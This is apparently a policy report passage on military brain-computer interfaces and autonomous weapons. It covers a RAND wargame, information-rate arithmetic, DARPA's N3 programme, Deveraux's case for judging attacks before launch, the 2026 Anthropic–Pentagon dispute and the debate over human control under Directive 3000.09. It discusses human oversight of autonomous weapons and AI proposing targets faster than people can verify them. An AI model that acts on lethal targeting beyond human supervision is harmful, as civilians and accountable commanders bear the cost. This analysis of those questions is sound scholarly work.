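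In the first scenario, the players had to clear a building. They thought the main difficulty was knowing where everyone was and what condition they were in. A leader would need to know "who is really scared, or dead", as one player put it, without spending time talking. The players therefore favoured tools for sharing information, though they disagreed about how much these would offer beyond what a radio already did. They said much less about controlling robots. Many of those with operational experience insisted that the shooter would still be a person with a rifle, because the task needed judgment and accountability.

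The second scenario, set around 2040, was an ambush with a casualty to evacuate. Both sides had drone swarms and autonomous weapons. Here the players were more interested in directing several machines at once and in medical care. One suggested an interface might give any combat medic the expertise of a surgeon.

Across both scenarios, players most favored help with decisions, direct control and physical enhancement, and rarely chose training or mental enhancement. They thought direct communication between brains could change operations the most but was also the riskiest tool.

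The players mainly doubted whether the devices would work reliably in combat. An interface for a drone swarm is useful only if the operator keeps control in bad conditions. One player found some of the tools too vague to judge. Some participants expected ordinary soldiers, especially infantry, to be sceptical, and thought soldiers might not want the government to have access to their minds. Two RAND analysts played the enemy and looked for ways to exploit the devices.

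Binnendijk and colleagues say they used a game because nobody can collect field data about devices that do not exist. They chose infantry combat in a city as a hard test, because technology helps least there and the soldiers are likely to be the most sceptical. They reason that if such devices seem useful even there, the idea deserves further study.

That is reasonable, but the test favored the brain interface. The players received imaginary devices that worked, and they didn't have to account for surgery, training or batteries. In the first scenario, they also had to assume that all other technology stayed at its current level, so they were comparing a future brain interface with 2018 radios. Nobody compared it with a better headset or good voice control. A game like this can uncover uses and fears that engineers have missed, such as the leader's wish to know who is frightened. It can't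 show that a brain interface would perform better than a cheaper device, or that it would work at all. The game supports RAND's conclusion that the technology "can likely be useful" only in the sense that experienced people could think of uses for it.

### How the devices read commands and workload

The most common non-invasive method is electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up tiny voltages from large groups of brain cells. The skull weakens these signals, so software generally cannot identify an arbitrary thought. Engineers therefore design systems that prompt the brain to produce one of a few recognisable responses. In one design, each command is a symbol that flickers in its own pattern. When the user looks at a symbol, activity in the visual part of the brain follows that pattern, and the software matches it to the command. In another, letters flash in turn,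 and the brain produces a characteristic wave about a third of a second after the user's chosen letter flashes.

This kind of "thought control" still requires the user to watch a screen. In the flicker design, an eye-tracking camera could do much the same job.

Implanted electrodes give a clearer signal. Surgeons usually place them in the part of the brain that controls movement. The user tries to move a hand, and software trained on earlier attempts translates the firing of nearby cells into cursor movements. The operation can cause bleeding and infection. Binnendijk and colleagues reported in 2020 that most implanted sensors lasted two to five years, and that the software needed regular recalibration because the cells shift relative to the electrodes.

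A workload monitor compares the user's current brain signals, and often eye movements, with recordings made when people were alert, busy or drowsy, so the user doesn't have to command anything. It has to distinguish only a few states, which change over minutes. Choosing among three workload levels once a minute requires less than 0.03 bits per second. Even a poor scalp signal can carry that much, so monitoring is a more realistic use of EEG than flying a drone.

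### Information rates

Engineers compare interfaces by how many bits of information they carry per second. Choosing one of *N* equally likely commands without error conveys log₂ *N* bits, so choosing one of eight conveys 3 bits. Errors reduce the amount. If the software picks the right command with probability *P* and its mistakes fall evenly on the other commands, each choice conveys

*B* = log₂ *N* + *P* log₂ *P* + (1 − *P*) log₂[(1 − *P*) / (*N* − 1)].

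With eight commands and 90 percent accuracy, *B* is about 2.25 bits, so one error in ten costs a quarter of the information.

Brain implants have quickly become faster, as measured in bits per second. In a 2017 Stanford study, three people with implants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives 8 bits per second for an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink and about 10 for a mouse. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that by January 2026, several of Neuralink's 21 users had exceeded the 8 to 10 bits per second that the company considers typical of a mouse. These users are paralyzed, so the implant replaces abilities that a healthy soldier still has.

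Neuralink measures the rate with a game in which the user clicks on squares in a grid. The public version has 30 rows and 30 columns, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. Each correct click is worth just under 10 bits, so 10 bits per second is about one correct click a second. The best score at Neuralink was 17.1 bits per second, presumably with an ordinary mouse, so a skilled mouse user is still clearly faster than someone using the brain interface.

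Comparable figures for military hand controllers are hard to find, so this section uses figures for the mouse instead. The table takes its rates from *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* and Neuralink, and assumes that the user makes no errors.

| Interface | Bits per second | Time to choose one of eight commands |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EEG | About 1 | 3 seconds |
| Newer EEG headsets | 3–4 | 0.75–1 second |
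| Wristband that reads muscle signals | 8–12 | 0.25–0.4 seconds |
| Implant that moves a cursor | 8–10 | 0.3–0.4 seconds |
| Mouse | 8–10 | 0.3–0.4 seconds |

Suppose an operator can give a drone one of eight commands, such as "stop", "climb" or "return". Choosing one of eight takes 3 bits, so an interface that carries 1 bit per second needs 3 seconds to send the command. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. At 4 bits per second, the command takes 0.75 seconds and the drone covers 15 metres. The slower interface might be adequate for sending a drone to its next waypoint, but neither would suit manual flying, which needs continuous small corrections.

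The average rate also doesn't show how often a device makes errors. A device can reach 4 bits per second by taking 0.75 seconds per command and never being wrong, or by taking 0.56 seconds and choosing the wrong command one time in ten. The second device might be acceptable for moving a cursor, but not for releasing a weapon. Requiring the operator to confirm each choice with a yes or no adds another bit, which raises the total time to 4 seconds at the lower rate and 1 second at the higher.

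Some published rates are much higher. *High-Density EEG Enables the Fastest Visual Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) gives a peak of 61 bits per second for a scalp device with 40 targets. But this is a theoretical limit that counts only the 0.04 seconds the user spends looking at each target, not the time needed to move the eyes. That is about 2.4 bits per choice, which by the formula above means the software was right only about 63 percent of the time. Including half a second for each eye movement lowers the rate to about 4.5 bits per second.

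The implant maker Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. But its poster for the same benchmark (Paradromics, 2026) listed its clinical study as yet to start. The rate therefore shows how much information the hardware can carry, but not how fast a patient can choose commands.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains why that difference may persist. People seem to make the choices that matter to a task at about 10 bits per second, whether they are typing, moving or remembering. More electrodes can make those choices easier to read, but the person still has to make the next one. Jiang allows that the brain may form plans faster than the body can express them. The military case for very fast command by thought depends on this possibility, which nobody has shown to be true.

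A new interface can also reduce only the delay that the current interface causes. Suppose an operator takes 4 seconds to understand an alert, 3 seconds to decide and 0.4 seconds to press a button. A perfect brain interface would eliminate the time spent pressing the button, cutting the total from 7.4 to 7 seconds, or about 5 percent. An EEG interface at 1 bit per second would take 3 seconds to send a 3-bit command, raising the total to 10 seconds.

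The benefit is greater when the person already knows what to do. In *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025), one paralysed person with an implant reacted faster than a group of 20 able-bodied people in both a simple test and a braking test. This is plausible because the software reads the attempt to move before any muscle has to act. But the participant was significantly less accurate than the group in the simple test. An emergency stop could be a good use for such an interface if false alarms were rare and an unnecessary stop did little harm.

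Besides speed, these devices offer hands-free control, so a soldier can carry something else while operating a robot. The players in RAND's game valued this. But voice control also leaves the hands free, and it doesn't require an implant or a helmet with electrodes.

### DARPA's N3 programme

The best-known military attempt to avoid surgery is Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, or N3, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in March 2018. DARPA wanted portable devices that could both read from and write to several points in the brain at once. The intended users were able-bodied service members, and possible uses included drone control, cyber defence and multitasking (DARPA, *Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology*, 2018). A year later the agency chose six teams: Battelle, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, PARC, Rice and Teledyne (DARPA, *Six Paths to the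 Nonsurgical Future of Brain-Machine Interfaces*, 2019).

Al Emondi, who managed the programme, justified it by the speed of future war. Battelle's *Mind-Controlled Drones and Robots* (2020) reports his hope that commanders could "remain meaningfully involved in dynamic operations that unfold at rapid speed." But a faster interface cannot keep commanders involved if they need more time to understand the situation and decide than the machines allow.

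The teams tried ultrasound, light, and magnetic and electric fields. They aimed to match the performance of implanted electrodes without surgery, within four years. One team leader called the timetable "aggressive", according to IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Funds Ambitious Brain-Machine Interface Program*.

Battelle's team used tiny particles that convert magnetic energy into electrical energy and back. After the first phase, Battelle reported that it had demonstrated the basic physics, including activating brain cells without contact. In the second phase, the team planned to improve writing information to the brain and to make many channels work reliably. This was useful laboratory progress, but still far from a soldier directing a drone. Particles inside the brain are also harder to accept than a removable helmet, even if they don't require surgery.

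DARPA expected published N3 results to help people outside the agency consider the technology. But no final comparison between the six devices and implants seems to be public as of early December 2026. The public evidence does not show that N3 met its target, though some teams may have succeeded without announcing it.

Public information about military work in 2025 and 2026 is also thin. The subject still interests American planners. *Augmentation Nation* (2025), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers the implications of human enhancement for US strategy, operations and governance. The evidence on China is older. Binnendijk and colleagues wrote in 2020 that devices which monitor workers' performance and emotions were increasingly common in Chinese factories, public transport and armed forces. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in 2021 that the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science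 was leading the country's experiments in augmentation. These accounts don't show Chinese soldiers controlling weapons with their brains, and neither China nor the United States appears to have announced that its troops use a brain interface to direct drones or weapons in the field.

The visible progress is mostly medical and commercial. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a user who typed 22 words a minute with an error rate of 1.6 percent. That speed is remarkable for someone who cannot use their hands, but it would be slow for a soldier who can use a keyboard.

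### Nearer alternatives

Workload monitoring fits well with variable autonomy. If the software detects an overloaded operator, it could move routine tasks to the machine, delay a minor alert or offer control to a colleague. American military laboratories were already working on such monitoring when RAND wrote its study. The Army was fitting EEG sensors into helmets 3D-printed for individual users, and the Air Force was developing a camera-based system to detect pilots' stress and workload. In the short term, the UK Ministry of Defence would use monitoring to improve training and the way headquarters work.

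The signal is hard to interpret. Software that works for one person or task may fail for another. A low reading doesn't show that the operator has understood the situation or made a sound decision, because someone who has missed the danger may also look relaxed. A monitor can still help to decide when to send an alert or share out the work.

Augmented reality adds computer images to the user's view of the world, and is meant to improve the flow of information from machine to operator. Pilots have used simple versions for decades. The UK Ministry of Defence reported in 2021 that the Royal Navy was testing augmented-reality glasses on the bridges of its frigates, and imagined displays that would mark friendly forces, enemies and civilians. Such displays could spare an operator from comparing a map, a video and a radio message. But the marks depend on accurate data, and a wrong label over a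 person may be more convincing than a wrong dot on a map. The ministry also warned that the data network could become a single point of failure.

Interfaces can also use touch and sound. A vibrating belt can show which way is north, and a sensor could warn of explosives by sound or vibration. Such devices put less strain on the eyes, which most operators already overuse.

Voice control is the most obvious alternative to brain interfaces. A soldier can say one of eight command words in about half a second, which conveys roughly 6 bits per second if the software understands the word. Voice control fails when the soldier must stay silent or the surroundings are very loud. To meet the need for silence, DARPA funded research in 2009 on communicating without speech by analysing brain signals. But most drone crews do not need to be silent for most of a mission, so voice, a wristband or a better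 controller could bring many of the benefits of a brain interface sooner. Armed forces could compare all of these on the same task, which would be more informative than asking players whether they want a hypothetical device.

Improvements measured in a laboratory may not help in the field. *Military Human Augmentation* (2025), published by the British defence website The Wavell Room, makes this point mainly about exoskeletons, the powered or unpowered frames that support a soldier's body. It reports that the measured gains did not yet translate convincingly into military usefulness, and that supplying power remained a problem. Electronic headsets also need batteries, which a soldier has to carry.

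### Objections and the planners' replies

Hacking worries advocates of brain interfaces as well as critics. RAND's enemy team warned that a connection to the brain could reveal a soldier's fears, knowledge or state of mind. An enemy who hacked a hand controller might take the drone, but would learn much less about the operator. If a brain interface could also send signals to the brain, an attacker might use it to confuse the soldier or impair movement. Binnendijk and colleagues thought false commands would be difficult to send in the near term, but took the general danger seriously. They proposed secure networks, shielding and ordinary radios as a backup. Shielding adds weight and can restrict vision, and a backup helps only if soldiers keep practising with it.

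The devices could also give away a soldier's position. The UK Ministry of Defence warned that an enemy could easily detect the electromagnetic emissions of powered equipment, including brain interfaces. Its planners said designers could reduce such weaknesses if they considered them from the start. Detection is less of a concern for an operator in a distant headquarters than for infantry trying to hide. Radios and drone controllers emit signals too, but a brain interface that needs another transmitter adds to the risk.

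Soldiers are less free than civilians to refuse an implant, because they live under orders and refusing could harm their careers. The British and German planners ask, but don't answer, whether refusing augmentation would count as disobeying a lawful command and whether augmenting someone by force would be assault. Binnendijk and colleagues report that some ethicists consider even non-invasive brain stimulation inappropriate for the armed forces at present, because soldiers have limited autonomy and the long-term risks are unknown. They suggest a way to object outside the chain of command, like the channel through which American diplomats can dissent from policy. This would help, but it would not remove the pressure on soldiers whose promotion or place in a unit depends on accepting the device.

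Monitoring without surgery can be intrusive too. A squad leader learns how people are coping by living and training with them. A distant general who can see their stress levels may overrule the leader because of a reading, without knowing the person. Soldiers may also wonder whether a record of fear or fatigue will follow them into their next posting. RAND's report recommends setting privacy rules before the Pentagon adopts the technology, and asks whether the Pentagon should make such data anonymous or delete it after a time.

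The obligations continue after service. US law already makes the government responsible for disabilities that result from it. Removing or downgrading an implant might require surgery, and a veteran could find it hard to live without an ability the implant had provided. The UK Ministry of Defence says that preparing people to give up their augmentations will be as important as augmenting them. If sensors last two to five years, as they did in 2020, a soldier with a 20-year career would need between four and ten of them. Someone would have to budget for all this care decades ahead, including for devices whose makers may have gone out of business.

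Intention poses a separate problem for weapons. RAND's toolbox included launching a weapon "simply by exercising a thought", but Jiang explains that the brain can prepare an action that the person then cancels. Software that acts on the preparation would be faster than a trigger because it leaves the operator less time to reconsider. Requiring a separate confirmation would protect the operator's choice but sacrifice some of the speed that made the device attractive.

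Drone Wars, a British organisation that campaigns against armed drones, objected to the whole direction of the work. Its *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* (2021) described the British-German paper as "disturbing" and criticised the paper's call for more investment. The group's *Cyborg Dawn?* (2023) lists British research interests such as brain stimulation, augmented reality and changes to soldiers' gut bacteria.

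Officials reply mostly by pointing to rivals. Strategic Command (2021), the part of the British armed forces then responsible for the think tank, argued that falling behind in augmentation could be even more dangerous than falling behind in cyber warfare. The planners wrote that adversaries would not observe the same ethical and legal limits, and that governments should decide the future of augmentation rather than ethicists or public opinion.

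As with teaming, rivalry alone does not show that brain interfaces work better than voice commands or hand controllers. The planners are right that a "wait and see" policy could leave a country unprepared. But a country can run trials, publish the results and write rules on consent without committing to use the devices in combat.

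## The case for deciding before launch

A brain interface, like a control stick, is useless once the enemy cuts the link to the weapon. Some planners prefer weapons that can finish an attack without that link. They argue that people can exercise all the necessary judgment when they plan and authorise the attack. Deveraux, a US Army major and strategist, makes the fullest recent case for this view in his War College monograph.

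### Why judge early

Once an artillery crew fires a shell, nobody can stop it from landing, even if a bus drives into the impact area ten seconds later. Armies accept this because someone has already considered who is in the area, how good the intelligence is and whether the target is worth the risk. Advocates of deciding before launch see an autonomous weapon as a similar case with a longer delay between launch and impact. Deveraux cites a paper that US diplomats submitted to United Nations talks in 2018, in which they compared a weapon programmed to operate only inside an enemy headquarters complex to artillery fired at that complex.

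The quality of the decision is a better argument for deciding before launch than Deveraux's claim that a human is always in the loop. Before launch, a commander may have hours, a staff, maps and several sources of intelligence, while an operator in the last seconds of an attack may have a shaky picture and no time to question it. If the final approval is little more than a reflex, requiring it adds hardly any judgment and forces the weapon to keep a link that the enemy can jam. The requirement may also shift the blame for a bad plan onto the most junior person involved.

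Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary behind the Third Offset, proposed a similar standard in 2021. Deveraux reports that Work thought a commander had used appropriate judgment if the weapon's release was "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack." Work considered direct human control over every part of an engagement impractical.

The argument is strongest for rare, distinctive targets in places with few civilians. Air defence radars are the obvious example, since they emit recognisable signals and are often deep in enemy territory, where a data link is least reliable. A commander who insists on a live link there may have to risk a pilot or leave the radar alone.

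### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux complains that Directive 3000.09 explains how to get approval for developing an autonomous weapon but gives little guidance on when a commander may use one. The directive uses the word "appropriate" nearly two dozen times. He wants the Pentagon to specify what people must do before launch, and groups the requirements into certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

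Certification means that the people who plan for these weapons have trained on them and passed a test. Deveraux would put one organisation in charge of doctrine and training, such as the Army's artillery school or its aviation school. Operators would earn a formal qualification through classroom work and simulated missions, much as soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes already do.

Deveraux would let a division or joint task force approve the weapon's release for the most controversial missions, deep in enemy territory, and a brigade or even a battalion approve it for the rest. He warns against reserving the decision for the defence secretary, which would turn a tactical tool into a strategic one. He also proposes that normal planning for a lawful attack, by a certified staff, should count as the "appropriate" judgment that the directive requires. This is the most important part of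 his framework because it means no further judgment is required after launch.

Some of Deveraux's restrictions are general, and others are set for each mission. The Pentagon might forbid autonomous attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. The staff would then work through a checklist covering flight paths, the area of attack, how long the weapon may go without human contact, and the reason for using it. Deveraux prefers a list of forbidden uses because a list of permitted ones would leave commanders less room to respond to circumstances.

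Accountability covers what happens when something goes wrong, which he regards as inevitable. Units would have to report and investigate unintended attacks, and might enter them in a database like the one the armed forces keep for aviation accidents. He does not think commanders should be fired for every accident.

### A minefield in the air

One of Deveraux's three missions is terrain denial, which means keeping the enemy out of an area. Armies have traditionally used mines for this. He imagines replacing the mines with loitering munitions, which are drones that circle over an area and dive into targets that match a description. In one scenario, the drones watch a road the enemy must use to bring up fuel and ammunition.

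Certified operators would join the planning at headquarters, and a published order would authorize a named commander to start the mission. The restrictions would set the boundaries and hours of the attack, and might allow the drones to strike only when they detect a bulk fuel carrier or three or more vehicles together. Surveillance aircraft would check the results afterwards.

A minefield of drones has advantages over mines buried in the road. The commander can switch the drones off to let neutral traffic through, or move them when the battle moves. But switching them off requires a link, and Deveraux would let the drones continue alone where distance or poor communications make supervision impossible. The drones may therefore be impossible to switch off where the commander most wants autonomy.

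The restrictions in this example are also too loose. Three vehicles together could be a supply column, an aid convoy or three families leaving a town. Most supply trucks have wheels, so the scenario would break one of the general restrictions Deveraux suggests. He gives a safer rule for another version of the minefield, in which the drones attack only armoured or tracked vehicles. On a supply route, drones following that rule would let most of the fuel through.

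Accountability is the weakest part of this case. Deveraux acknowledges that the drones could strike without anyone knowing, and proposes later surveillance to confirm what they hit. If nobody carries out that surveillance, or the wreckage is ambiguous, no investigation will start.

### Mines and older munitions as precedents

Deveraux uses history to show that the US military has long let machines make the final choice of target. His best example is the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them, but ignored surface ships. Once a crew had laid and activated it, nobody had to approve the attack. The Navy relied on it to help stop Soviet submarines from passing between Greenland, Iceland and Britain.

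Specialists disagree about whether mines count as autonomous. T. X. Hammes, who writes on future warfare, argued in The Cove that they essentially are, because they kill without a further human decision. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, replies that a mine cannot move or search. Deveraux thinks this focuses too much on the weapon and too little on the person who chose where to put it.

Scharre's distinction matters even from that person's point of view. Someone who lays a mine knows exactly where it is and what will set it off, such as a certain weight, while someone who releases a searching drone knows only the area it will search and how its software performed in tests. The drone is the better weapon in other respects, since it can ignore a tractor and will run out of power in hours, while a land mine can kill a farmer decades after the war.

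Anti-personnel mines kept killing civilians long after the fighting ended, so most of the world's states banned them under a 1997 treaty, which the United States did not join. The precedent is therefore that armies have accepted weapons nobody controls after laying them, and that many governments came to regret it.

The older munitions that Deveraux discusses could search areas of very different sizes. After the Gulf War of 1991, the US Army developed an artillery shell called Sense and Destroy Armor, which released two submunitions that each searched for a vehicle as it fell. Army gunners used it in Iraq in 2003 and destroyed nearly 50 vehicles. The search area was only about 150 metres across, or roughly 0.018 square kilometres. A drone searching a square ten kilometres on each side covers over 5,000 times as much ground.

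The weapons that searched more widely had less success. The Navy fielded a version of the Tomahawk missile in the 1980s that could hunt for a ship over the horizon, but never fired it at an enemy. The Air Force and Army tested the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that could search a broad area for vehicles. Work says the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders feared unintended attacks, especially as the search grew larger or longer. Deveraux also blames cost, which cheap drones have since reduced. Still, these cases support Deveraux's argument less than he suggests, because the military readily used the weapon with a tiny search area but held back from the ones that most resemble today's proposals.

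### The Anthropic dispute and the June order

In February 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, quarrelled publicly over who sets the limits on military use of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out its use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, defence secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court.

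Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons. The company did not oppose such weapons in principle, and Amodei allowed that they might one day be critical to national defence. The Pentagon objected that a private company should not decide what the armed forces may do. Both points can be right, because a supplier has no democratic mandate to veto a mission but may know better than any planner how its software fails. Deveraux's certification pillar depends on that knowledge. As Tan observes, the dispute also brought the directive's definitions into a much wider public debate, but it did not make them any clearer.

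President Trump signed his memorandum on military AI on June 5. *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) connects it directly to the quarrel. The White House told agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. They must also ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly violates the policy, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, with exceptions of up to a year.

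The memorandum contains little about human control of weapons. Its only reference to human oversight is a complaint that competitors neglect it, and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear. It holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties and free speech, but that passage does not mention targeting. The new version of Directive 3000.09 must respect "the chain of command and operational authorities", a condition that a fully autonomous weapon could meet if an authorized officer had released it.

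The closest thing to a rule on human control is the requirement that AI systems be controllable. The White House defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed." A strict reading would exclude a drone that nobody can contact, but under a loose one an officer could comply by studying the results the next morning and withdrawing the software. A classified annex, also due within 90 days, may clarify which reading the government intends.

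### The argument over the directive

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a hurried revision would weaken testing and lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He also raised the possibility that an enemy could trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, so that the country would close its bases or airspace to US forces. Most of the debate overlooks this possibility. Gallego asked for answers by June 26. He had received none when NOTUS interviewed him later that month.

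Others worry less about the revision. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be out of date in six months and would have to account for what rivals were doing. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version at the Pentagon, said he expected the military to insist on reliable weapons regardless of the new text. He would rather have Congress write the human role into law.

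Much of the argument still concerns a human-in-the-loop rule that the directive does not contain. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that officials and world leaders keep citing this rule, and CSIS noted that a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office did so in 2021. People who believe the rule exists may think that revising the directive would abolish it.

Outsiders also cannot tell how well the real rules work. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the senior reviews the directive requires, a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. Tan found no reports that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no official statement that it had not.

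The Senate Armed Services Committee went further than the White House in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the senators endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or terminate its attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. Weapons would also have to record how they selected targets. The bill would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

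The draft is consistent with Deveraux's view of accountability, since it would set up a repository for failures and near misses, but it differs from his view of what happens after launch. If courts or Pentagon lawyers read the rule on intervention to mean that an operator must be able to stop a weapon throughout its flight, the rule would prohibit his drones over the supply road whenever they lost their link. If they read it to require only that the weapon have an abort command, which may or may not get through, the rule would allow his scenario. The senators kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the text, and much of the old uncertainty about its meaning remains.

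### Autonomous Warfare Command

While that argument continued, Hegseth reorganised the forces that would use the weapons. In July he created a single manager for uncrewed systems, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On September 30, in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), on the same level as the headquarters that run American operations in Europe or the Pacific.

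*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes at length from a November 30 memo that sets out the command's approved mission and timetable. The command is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with the services and industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". It should also deliver lasting combat power and win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more to fight the drones than the United States spends to supply them. The Pentagon wants the command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, and plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7.

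The mission statement shows that the command's leaders will have to report progress on speed, scale and cost. It does not mention human control, but this doesn't show that anyone plans to remove people from decisions, because mission statements are short and the command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09.

Deveraux wants an organisation to own training and doctrine, and the command could still become that organisation. The memo set a December 4 deadline for telling the services which robotics career fields to create, a first step towards certified operators. Congress may also have a say, because a new combatant command needs legislation. The Senate committee's draft would create a similar command responsible for joint training and doctrine. If Congress does not act in time, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

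### When the plan no longer fits

The most serious objection to deciding before launch is that conditions keep changing afterward. In Tan's example, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one, and it is uncertain whether the commander who approved the attack would be held responsible for an unlawful strike.

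When targets move, an attack can quickly become different from the one the commander approved. A tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour can go 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. After 40 minutes the circle is four times as large. If the commander approved an attack on a tank formation in a field, a weapon that follows the tanks may end up searching villages that nobody examined during planning.

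Advocates reply that this is what the restrictions are for. The commander can confine the swarm to the original field and make it return or destroy itself if it finds nothing there. This answers the legal worry, but the tanks escape. Each extra kilometre the commander allows makes the weapon more useful but the original judgment less relevant. Deveraux would also let the required certainty vary, demanding a lot for a planned attack near civilians and less when the enemy is about to overrun a position.

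Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, disagrees with him most sharply about close-range ground combat. Ramos led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, his snipers, his machine-gun team and intercepted enemy radio messages all indicated the same target. He authorised his men to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. He now thinks software that combined the sensor feeds might have helped him, but that a person must still make the decision.

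His story alone doesn't prove this. A human leader was present, had good information and was still wrong, so an advocate of autonomy could use the same story to argue the opposite. Ramos's better argument is about scenes that a planner cannot describe in advance. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers judge which from behaviour and context. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Deveraux expects the first such weapons to stay far from civilians and friendly troops, so the two men may disagree about few missions in the next few years. They do disagree about the position that is about to fall, where Deveraux would accept less certainty and Ramos would trust a machine least.

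### When planners cannot predict the software

Even if conditions on the ground don't change, planners may misjudge how the software will respond to them. Suppose an area contains 10 enemy rocket launchers and 1,000 other vehicles. The software recognises 90 percent of the launchers and mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for launchers. With enough drones to attack everything it identifies as a launcher, it would strike, on average, 9 launchers and 10 other vehicles. If the area held only 20 other vehicles, it would still strike an average of 9 launchers, but only 0.2 other vehicles.

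This supports the case for deciding before launch, because it shows that choosing where to attack can matter more than watching the attack. But planners can choose well only if they know roughly how many other vehicles are in the area and how often the software makes mistakes. They measure the error rate in tests, but the enemy then tries to raise it with decoys and camouflage.

C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published Deveraux's monograph, has argued that commanders probably need explainable AI even more than accurate AI, since explanations let them assess risk and adjust their controls. Deveraux doubts that modern software can always be explained, and suggests that the Pentagon may have to rely more on audits after the event. That is a considerable concession, because he wants people to make their judgements before launch. An audit can improve later missions, but the commander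 still has to approve a weapon whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

Planning can also go wrong. According to NOTUS, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school early in the 2026 war with Iran. Their data, reportedly out of date, labelled the school a military facility. Limits on time and area would not have protected it, because the planners had chosen it as the target. Someone watching live video before impact might have noticed the children, but might also have trusted the data.

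Planners are also losing some of the time that made early judgment attractive. NOTUS reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of that war, or one every 86 seconds, although many people work in parallel and can prepare targets beforehand. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI may propose targets faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Staff who approve a machine's list at that pace are in much the same position as the operator with two seconds to veto a strike.

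Deveraux would reply that the armed forces should slow down where it matters, with certified staff, a checklist and a commander who signs for the result. He also expects them to learn from their accidents, as military aviation has. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because pilots fly constantly in peacetime, which lets safety officers find and correct faults before a war. Autonomous weapons will meet a determined enemy only in wartime, and an enemy who discovers a fault has every reason to exploit it before investigators finish their work.

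## The case for human control on grounds of law and responsibility

If a weapon will choose its own target, a person can judge the attack only before activating it. Deveraux takes this as a reason to plan carefully and then let the weapon work. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, starts from the same fact but concludes that armies may use such weapons only within narrow limits. Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many governments want a treaty to impose limits. Their standard, which they usually call meaningful human control, is that people must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force.

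### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, gives anyone who plans an attack three main duties. Under distinction, they may attack only combatants and military objectives. Under proportionality, they must not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under precautions, they must take feasible steps to check the target, reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

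In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the ICRC (2026) argues that these duties fall on people, because states and armies can act only through them. Software may measure and count, but a commander has to decide whether its output is good enough for a particular attack. Autonomous weapons make this difficult. Once someone activates the weapon, it strikes whatever its sensors match to a "target profile", such as the shape and heat of a type of vehicle. The commander doesn't know which object will match, or exactly when and where. (By this definition a mine is a crude autonomous weapon, which puts the ICRC on Hammes's side of his disagreement with Scharre.)

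Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. The ICRC treats every strike as a separate attack that begins at activation, because no human assesses anything after that. Several existing rules on mines similarly apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine. Whoever activates the weapon must therefore judge in advance every strike it might make anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes.

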